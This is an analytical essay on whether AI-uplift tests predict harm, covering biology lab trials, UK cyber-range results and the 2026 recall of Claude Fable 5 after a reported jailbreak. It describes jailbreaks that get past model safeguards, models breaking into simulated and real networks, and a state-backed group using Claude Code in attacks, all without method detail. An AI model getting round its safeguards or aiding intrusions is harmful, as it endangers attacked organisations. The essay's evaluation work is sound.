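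Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked without corrections, and even the best had two critical failures. It is hard to say how much an improvement from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 matters, since protocols at either level would fail unless the user found and corrected the mistakes at the bench. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8, or 10% of the possible failures, as notable, but it did not derive that threshold from an estimate of risk. The groups were also small, and people using Opus 4.6 surprisingly made more critical failures than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial, who averaged 5.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic acknowledges that different conditions may explain some of the differences.

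### A pilot at Los Alamos

A person who has a good protocol still has to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much AI helps with this step. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. The participants had to put a harmless piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

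On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still have been in the AI group about a quarter of the time by chance. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck.

The pilot was more useful for what it taught the researchers about running such trials. An earlier version of the AI set-up, which could talk and see through a camera, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. People found o1 better, but complained that its long answers slowed them down. The task was also too easy to show much improvement, since most people managed it without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete with the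 internet alone. They also doubt that such trials will ever be large enough for conventional statistics, and suggest that researchers concentrate on recording how and where AI helps.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial 15 times the size of the pilot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

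Three of the five tasks, which the researchers called the core, model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring amounts of RNA.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stricter safeguards the month before. Network filters blocked the other group from using AI,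 and neither group could email anyone or post questions on forums. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main measure before the work began.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The table combines rates from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account of the trial.

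| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, with 79.7% of those with AI succeeding compared with 62.5% of those without it. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

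The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, but blind assessment and a measure registered in advance made the result hard to bias.

### What nine completions can show

Nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to measure an effect with any precision. The five successes among 76 people without AI could easily come from an underlying success rate anywhere between about 2% and 15%, and the four among 77 people with AI from a rate between about 1% and 13%. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead.

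Hong and colleagues report that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters, or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The tasks were much harder than the researchers had planned for, as they had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

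To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, and allowed for some people being more able than others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. The interval for the main result also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, as the two measure different things.

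The pooled interval makes it unlikely that these models multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by more than 2.7. It is consistent with a doubling and with no effect. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than a planned one.

Some worries about AI and biology concern larger effects. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that a safety trial should be able to detect, and Anthropic linked fivefold uplift in its planning trial to significant added risk. Hong and colleagues did not set up their trial as a formal test of the fivefold threshold, and completing a laboratory task isn't the same as scoring well on a plan. But a fivefold increase in laboratory success would be hard to reconcile with either interval.

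Uplift on single tasks could compound, because an attacker must complete several. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. There is little sign of this in the trial. Under the same statistical model, the estimated uplift for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The steps were also not independent. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both. At least 5% did, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. A would-be attacker might well resemble those few more than the average participant, but the trial has far too few of them to measure AI's effect on their success.

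### High scores, little success at the bench

This trial supports critics of biology tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in it, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If a score like that meant that beginners with the model could do what virologists do, many more than four of the 77 should have finished. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' study is a particular problem for the tests. Their beginners used models of the same generation to answer questions, and the interval for uplift started at 2.63, while the pooled interval for laboratory work ended at 2.62. The two studies used different tasks and people, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but uplift on test questions was plainly a poor guide to uplift in the laboratory.

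The evidence only partly supports the usual explanation, which is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, manual skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In support of it, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI also managed to grow cells, which surprised the researchers. AI seemed to help least with assembling DNA, much of which is done on a computer, because the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis for the argument that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

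Beginners may also have used the models badly. Experts write the questions in virology benchmarks, using technical language and including the relevant details. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, or notice when an answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells or equipment. More practice might not have helped, because participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

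Defenders of the tests answer that the trial understates what an attacker could do. Participants had 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while an attacker might have a year. They had four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now well over a year old. But the researchers gave participants a working laboratory and every material they needed, and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the materials and join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

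The defenders' best evidence from the trial is that people with AI got further. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with AI than without it reached each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a group that takes an early lead will usually stay ahead. A statistical analysis that treats each task as a single sequence puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That suggests AI helped modestly, and some of the people who used it might have finished with more time.

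More worrying results have come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding is about writing protocols, where other trials have also found clear gains. The second is evidence that AI helps only to the extent that people without it fail at the same tasks, and in the Active Site trial many of them succeeded.

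The trial is evidence against taking a score above expert level to mean that a beginner with the model is as dangerous as an expert. It can't show whether higher scores go with more uplift. Researchers would need to repeat the same laboratory tasks with weaker and stronger models to see whether success rises with the score. Hong and colleagues instead let participants choose among several of the best models from one summer. The Los Alamos pilot used an older model, but its task and its ten participants were too different to allow a comparison with the trial.

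The result also suggests that models like Opus 4, which Anthropic restricted, gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory. If Anthropic had named in advance a study that could lift the restriction, this one would have been a reasonable choice. It would have supported looser safeguards for models of that generation, but it doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable in May, when nobody had the result. Anthropic has kept similar protections on later, more capable models. The trials with people that it reported for those models in 2026 were done on paper, not in a laboratory.

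### Beginners or experts?

Most trials use beginners because developers' thresholds are mostly about beginners. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without help, so it would be hard to tell what the model added. They also excluded people with no scientific training because they thought such people could not act on a model's instructions.

One reason to study experts is that trained scientists have attempted biological attacks before. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so a new model will probably help them before it helps anyone else. If developers wait for beginners to succeed in trials, they may learn late that a model already helps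 experts.

Whether AI adds more risk by helping beginners or by helping experts depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10 million people with a little scientific training and 100,000 with a relevant doctorate, and that one in a million people in each group would attempt an attack. We would then expect 10 attempts by beginners and 0.1 by experts. If AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, and an expert's from 2% to 3%, it adds 0.001 expected successful attacks in each group. A trial that reported ratios would still make beginners look like the bigger problem, because AI doubled their chance of success and raised the experts' by only half.

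Anthropic has begun to look at people between the two groups. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design protection for a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored only slightly higher, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. In separate exercises on weapons, people with the relevant expertise caught more of the model's errors, while others carried them into their plans.

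A model that lets a general biologist stand in for a rare specialist would bear directly on Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without it, but this is weak evidence. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping.

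Trials with experts are hard to run because experts are scarce and differ so much from one another that two small groups may not be comparable. One remedy is to have each expert do one task with the model and a similar task without it, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten beginners. In an essay published by METR, which evaluates AI models, a researcher on the Active Site trial writes that pilot studies with experts should begin now. Success is also hard to define, because it is harder to check whether a new design would work than whether someone has followed a known procedure.

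### Trials take longer than releases

According to the same essay, trials rarely inform the decision to release a particular model because they take too long. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

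According to the essay, the main barrier to such trials is a shortage of people who can organise them. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while the essay estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. The cost gap between trials and benchmarks can therefore be smaller than SecureBio's figures suggest, and it narrows further because models beat most benchmarks within months.

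Like SecureBio, the essay proposes checking quick tests against a few larger trials, with one about every six months. If a trial showed more uplift than the quick tests had suggested, developers would tighten their safeguards. Repeated trials would also allow comparisons between stronger and weaker models, which a single trial cannot. However, some models would be on the market for months before anyone tested them with people. The essay accepts this delay when the chance of misuse is low and the developer can still change the safeguards, but not when the release is irreversible. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

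That advice makes sense for preparing safeguards, but it is a weaker reason to switch them on, which is when they start to burden users. The essay draws the same distinction and suggests that companies think in advance about which results would lead them to switch safeguards on.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on all sorts of subjects. The table gives the median prediction for the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

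| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is a rare chance to check the intuitions of people like those who advise on thresholds, and the result partly supports the critics. The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, as did the trial's designers when they decided how many people to recruit. Both overestimated the effect, an error that would make a developer too strict. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off about how many beginners would succeed, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

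The virologists' two medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. But the trial's interval includes both figures, so it can't show which group judged the ratio better. A threshold for uplift depends more on this ratio than on how many beginners succeed without help.

The institute also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

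Parry and colleagues then had the forecasters imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, five times the 5% who did so without it. The median estimate for an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the scenario where half of the AI group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The forecasters evidently thought laboratory skill was one obstacle among several, since they expected risk to grow much more slowly than skill.

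These answers supply the missing link between a measured result and harm, and a developer could use them to set a cut-off. If the chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage rises from 0.3% to 0.7% in a given year, the expected loss for that year rises by $4 billion. Restrictions that prevented the whole increase would then be worth up to $4 billion. People could criticize this calculation more easily than an unexplained figure of 2.8.

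Any estimate of what a restriction is worth would still rest on judgement, and the forecasters' judgements were very far apart. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. Suppose a forecaster at 0.005% and another at 1% agreed that fivefold uplift would double the risk. That would add $50 million to the first forecaster's estimate of the expected loss and $10 billion to the second's. They could accept the same trial result and still disagree by a factor of 200 about what a restriction was worth.

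The range was much narrower in the second survey. The trial may have persuaded people, or they may have moved towards one another's answers. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial's results did not have a very different view of the danger. They started at 0.18% and moved to 0.10%.

Forecasts about trials can improve because later trials will show who was right. The median forecast was that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Active Site intends to repeat it. The outbreak estimates won't be corrected this way, because a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with nearly all of them.

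## Observed events in cybersecurity: later incidents and the recall of Claude Fable 5

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can check whether a worrying test result predicted harm without waiting decades. If they can show that any hazard proxy predicts harm, they should be able to do it in cybersecurity. During 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published several results on how well AI models attack simulated computer networks. By the end of the year, British and American agencies were reporting more real attacks that used AI.

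### Simulated networks and real break-ins

The AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. One range imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model became the first to finish this range in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

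The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because its test range had no defenders watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A month later, a newer version of the model finished the same range in six of ten attempts. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that it also finished a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, the best models had now saturated the institute's tests.

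The institute's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review, built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

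Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The table sets these results beside events outside the simulations.

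| 2026 | Test results | Events outside the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| April | First model finishes the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts | |
| May | A newer version finishes it in 6 of 10, and a second range in 3 of 10 | |
| June | | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will transform cyberattacks within months |
| July to September | | Models from four companies get into real outside systems during security tests |
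| September | | AI-assisted attacks begin a "marked rise", according to a later British report |
| October | | Campaigns that the FBI later warns about are under way |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra beats the hardest range in 12 of 12 attempts | |
| 5 December | | The FBI issues its warning |

The four companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means. These break-ins are closer to a direct check on the ranges than anything available in biology, because the models got into systems that nobody had built for a test. However, break-ins by basic means mostly show that some real systems are badly defended. That fits the institute's modest conclusion in April, but it doesn't show that models can defeat good defences.

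The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defence, reported the "marked rise". In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes attackers who ran legitimate security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access that resellers sold illegally. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

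*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI warned of similar campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The warning is hard to use as data because the bureau named no victims and gave no count of incidents, as noted in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The same article adds that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

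### Did the tests predict the attacks?

Models learned to take over simulated networks in the spring of 2026, and AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn. This order is consistent with the tests predicting harm, but it is weak evidence that they do, because models improved at almost everything that year. Mathematics scores also rose before the attacks, and nobody thinks they predicted the break-ins.

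According to ThreatRoundup, the tool at the centre of the FBI's warning came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. Because the tool is free and makes existing models easier to use for attacks, it could also explain a rise from September, even if the models had not improved since spring. Researchers can't separate the tool's effect from that of better models because they have no comparison group, such as attackers who had the tool but only weaker models.

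The models also differed. The institute's main results are for the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the NCSC blames cheap open models and resold access. By autumn, cheap models may have matched what Mythos Preview could do in April, in which case the April result was a few months' warning. Investigators could check this by recording which model each attacker used and comparing that model's range score with how often the attacks succeeded.

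AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in harm. If, to use invented figures, criminals carried out 1,000 attacks in both August and October, but the number using AI grew from 100 to 500, AI-assisted attacks would have increased fivefold with no extra victims. Something like this may have been happening. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported the marked rise, software makers were finding and fixing many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the flaws that attackers exploited (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The agency still expected an unprecedented rise in incidents.

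Attacks that use no new techniques can still do harm, because an attacker who can try old weaknesses on ten times as many organisations will find more that have not fixed them. But Zero Energy tests a different ability from the one behind the autumn's attacks. To pass it, a model has to find its own way into a hardened network, whereas the attackers were using known weaknesses on organisations that had neglected basic security. For attacks of that kind, the price of $50 a run may be more worrying than the result of 12 out of 12.

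*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws, with an average success rate of 100% compared with 85%. The two models were about equal at evasion, which matters when defenders are watching, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the steep rise in its scores reflected the skills that had improved but not the lack of progress in evasion. Irregular also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although the institute's network was hardened and GPT-6 Astra attacked it successfully 11 times. Irregular and the institute may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have helped GPT-6 Astra.

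The ranges can also miss danger. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. No model could finish the 32-step range at the time, but that failure did not prove the models were safe, because the range requires a model to do everything alone and real attackers can help it when it gets stuck.

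The record supports the ranges better than any comparable record supports the biology tests, but it falls well short of showing that they predict harm. The ranges clearly separate stronger models from weaker ones, and models have got into real systems. Nobody has shown that a higher score leads to more successful attacks. The closest thing to a real forecast came in June, when the Five Eyes warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months". The warning now looks about right, but it gave no numbers and covered AI's effect on cyber operations in general, not any one test.

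OpenAI had acted before most of this evidence existed. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4. The Zero Energy result later made this reasoning look sensible, but that result came from another test, not an observed attack.

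The NCSC also acted without waiting for proof that the test predicts harm. It responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Such advice imposes little burden and is useful even if the danger is smaller than the test suggests, so it needs much less evidence than withdrawing a model does.

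### An executive order, then a recall

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

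The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also stated that its section on releasing models did not authorise a mandatory licence.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA for help, and the agency said it believed users could remove Fable 5's safeguards (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, 2026).

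The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a source at the company told Axios. The Commerce Department's letter imposing export controls on both models arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

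The government says Anthropic left it no choice but to impose export controls. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic they would treat Fable 5 as the executive order's first test, and that the company then brushed off their concerns. By the government's account, the jailbreak gave users access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Another official called the controls a "last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP).

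Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says the government explicitly approved the release, as Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026), and a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later examined Amazon's report, in which Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

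Anthropic had strong reasons to play the problem down, because it was losing business every day the models were offline and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove notes. It also chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account, though. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, although Anthropic had given her a copy. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* found it odd that the government acted on abilities that "by all accounts" were not cutting-edge. Amazon has its own interests, as both a major investor in Anthropic and a developer of rival models.

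Even if Anthropic is right about the eight models, a jailbreak used for something minor could also have given users the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Anthropic says this one would not have, because it unlocked only some of the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. The officials thought it unlocked much more. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but outsiders have only second-hand accounts of the NSA's review.

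### In what sense was the recall arbitrary?

Technology policy analysts Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute condemned the government's "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls and said it would make companies delay new models (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026). Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047 and since advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Their criticism is more persuasive than Anthropic's own because none of the three is a natural ally of the company on regulation.

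The lack of reasons fits the recall best of the four complaints people make when they call a restriction arbitrary. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Officials later explained themselves to journalists, and they had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, since publishing the method would have helped attackers. But they could have told Anthropic in writing what kind of danger they feared without describing the method.

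Developers also could not have known where the cut-off lay. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The bar was a particular model rather than a test score. The NSA's threshold was not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the recall. One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Ten days earlier, the President had signed an order that disclaimed any such regime.

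The charge that the government treated like cases differently is harder to judge. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* objects that officials left GPT-5.5 alone, although it had finished the 32-step range in one of ten attempts. The early version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that large by chance more than half the time. The later version finished it in six of ten, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 6% of the time. Fable 5 also shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which was newer than both versions. The official's distinction is therefore reasonable if the jailbreak gave access to those stronger abilities. If it gave access only to what Amazon demonstrated, the cases were alike, because GPT-5.5 could do the same.

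The order also covered Mythos 5, which is harder to defend. Only trusted partners had access to it, and a flaw in Fable 5's filters was no evidence that those partners would misuse Mythos 5 or let it leak. The government itself restored a group of American organisations' access to Mythos 5 before it allowed Fable 5 to return.

The remaining complaint is that the evidence did not track harm. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. If so, testers would find one whether a model's protection was strong or weak, and finding one would be little evidence of weak protection (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The breadth of a jailbreak and the effort needed to find it would be more informative. The officials had some reason to worry, because Amazon reported its jailbreak only two days after the release. But before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and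 others had spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, and Anthropic says that none of them had found one.

The rule for weighing restrictions leads to the same dispute. If users could already get the same help from GPT-5.5, removing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm, and no estimate of the possible loss could justify it. If the jailbreak gave users abilities that no other public model had, suspending the model for a few weeks while engineers repaired the filters was a fairly moderate precaution. But the recall also interrupted work of the kind described in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, which reports that Anthropic's partners had used its model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

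Lawyers disagree about whether the recall was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government had a plausible legal basis but called the result a "standardless export letter". The Harvard Law Review essay expressed more doubt, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights or code, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Rozenshtein also noted that the order could have shut out foreign employees whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

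No test score prompted the recall, so it is a less useful example for critics of capability tests than it first appears. Officials acted under time pressure, with no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be. With a capability threshold, even one with an unproven cut-off, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to show. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and the bills now before Congress would try to create one.

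### The price of ending it

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary code, though Anthropic did not say how many more. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security, when some professionals were already complaining that the model refused routine work. Anthropic said the technique had given users only routine defensive help. If so, the company made its product worse for defenders to block something that was not dangerous, but users got some protection in exchange if the officials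 were right. The 99% figure doesn't show who is right, because it measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, not how much harm that technique could have done.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
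2. *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. *Ease of weaponization*: how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
4. *Discoverability*: how easily someone can find or obtain it.

The first criterion concerns marginal risk. It would have required officials in June to compare Fable 5's output with that of other models before they acted, so Anthropic's test of eight models would have been directly relevant.

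But as with the thresholds the scale resembles, no evidence yet shows that jailbreaks with higher ratings lead to more harm. The June proposal also gave no rule for combining the four ratings. Suppose raters scored Amazon's jailbreak from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gave it 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 5 for ease and 3 for discoverability. These invented scores add up to 10 out of 20, which looks moderately serious, but multiply to 15 out of 625, which looks trivial. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether an easy jailbreak that gives the user nothing new is treated as worrying or nearly harmless.

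Anthropic promised its fastest response for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. People could recognise that case without a validated scale, but the scale matters for less severe cases, where a developer or an official has to guess what a jailbreak might lead to.

Companies could check this scale within a few years, unlike a biology threshold. People find jailbreaks all the time, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate them. Developers could rate each jailbreak when they learn of it, then count how many people used it for real attacks before it was fixed. They would have to account for fixing the highly rated ones first, which leaves attackers less time to use them, because a dangerous jailbreak fixed in an hour would look harmless in the data.

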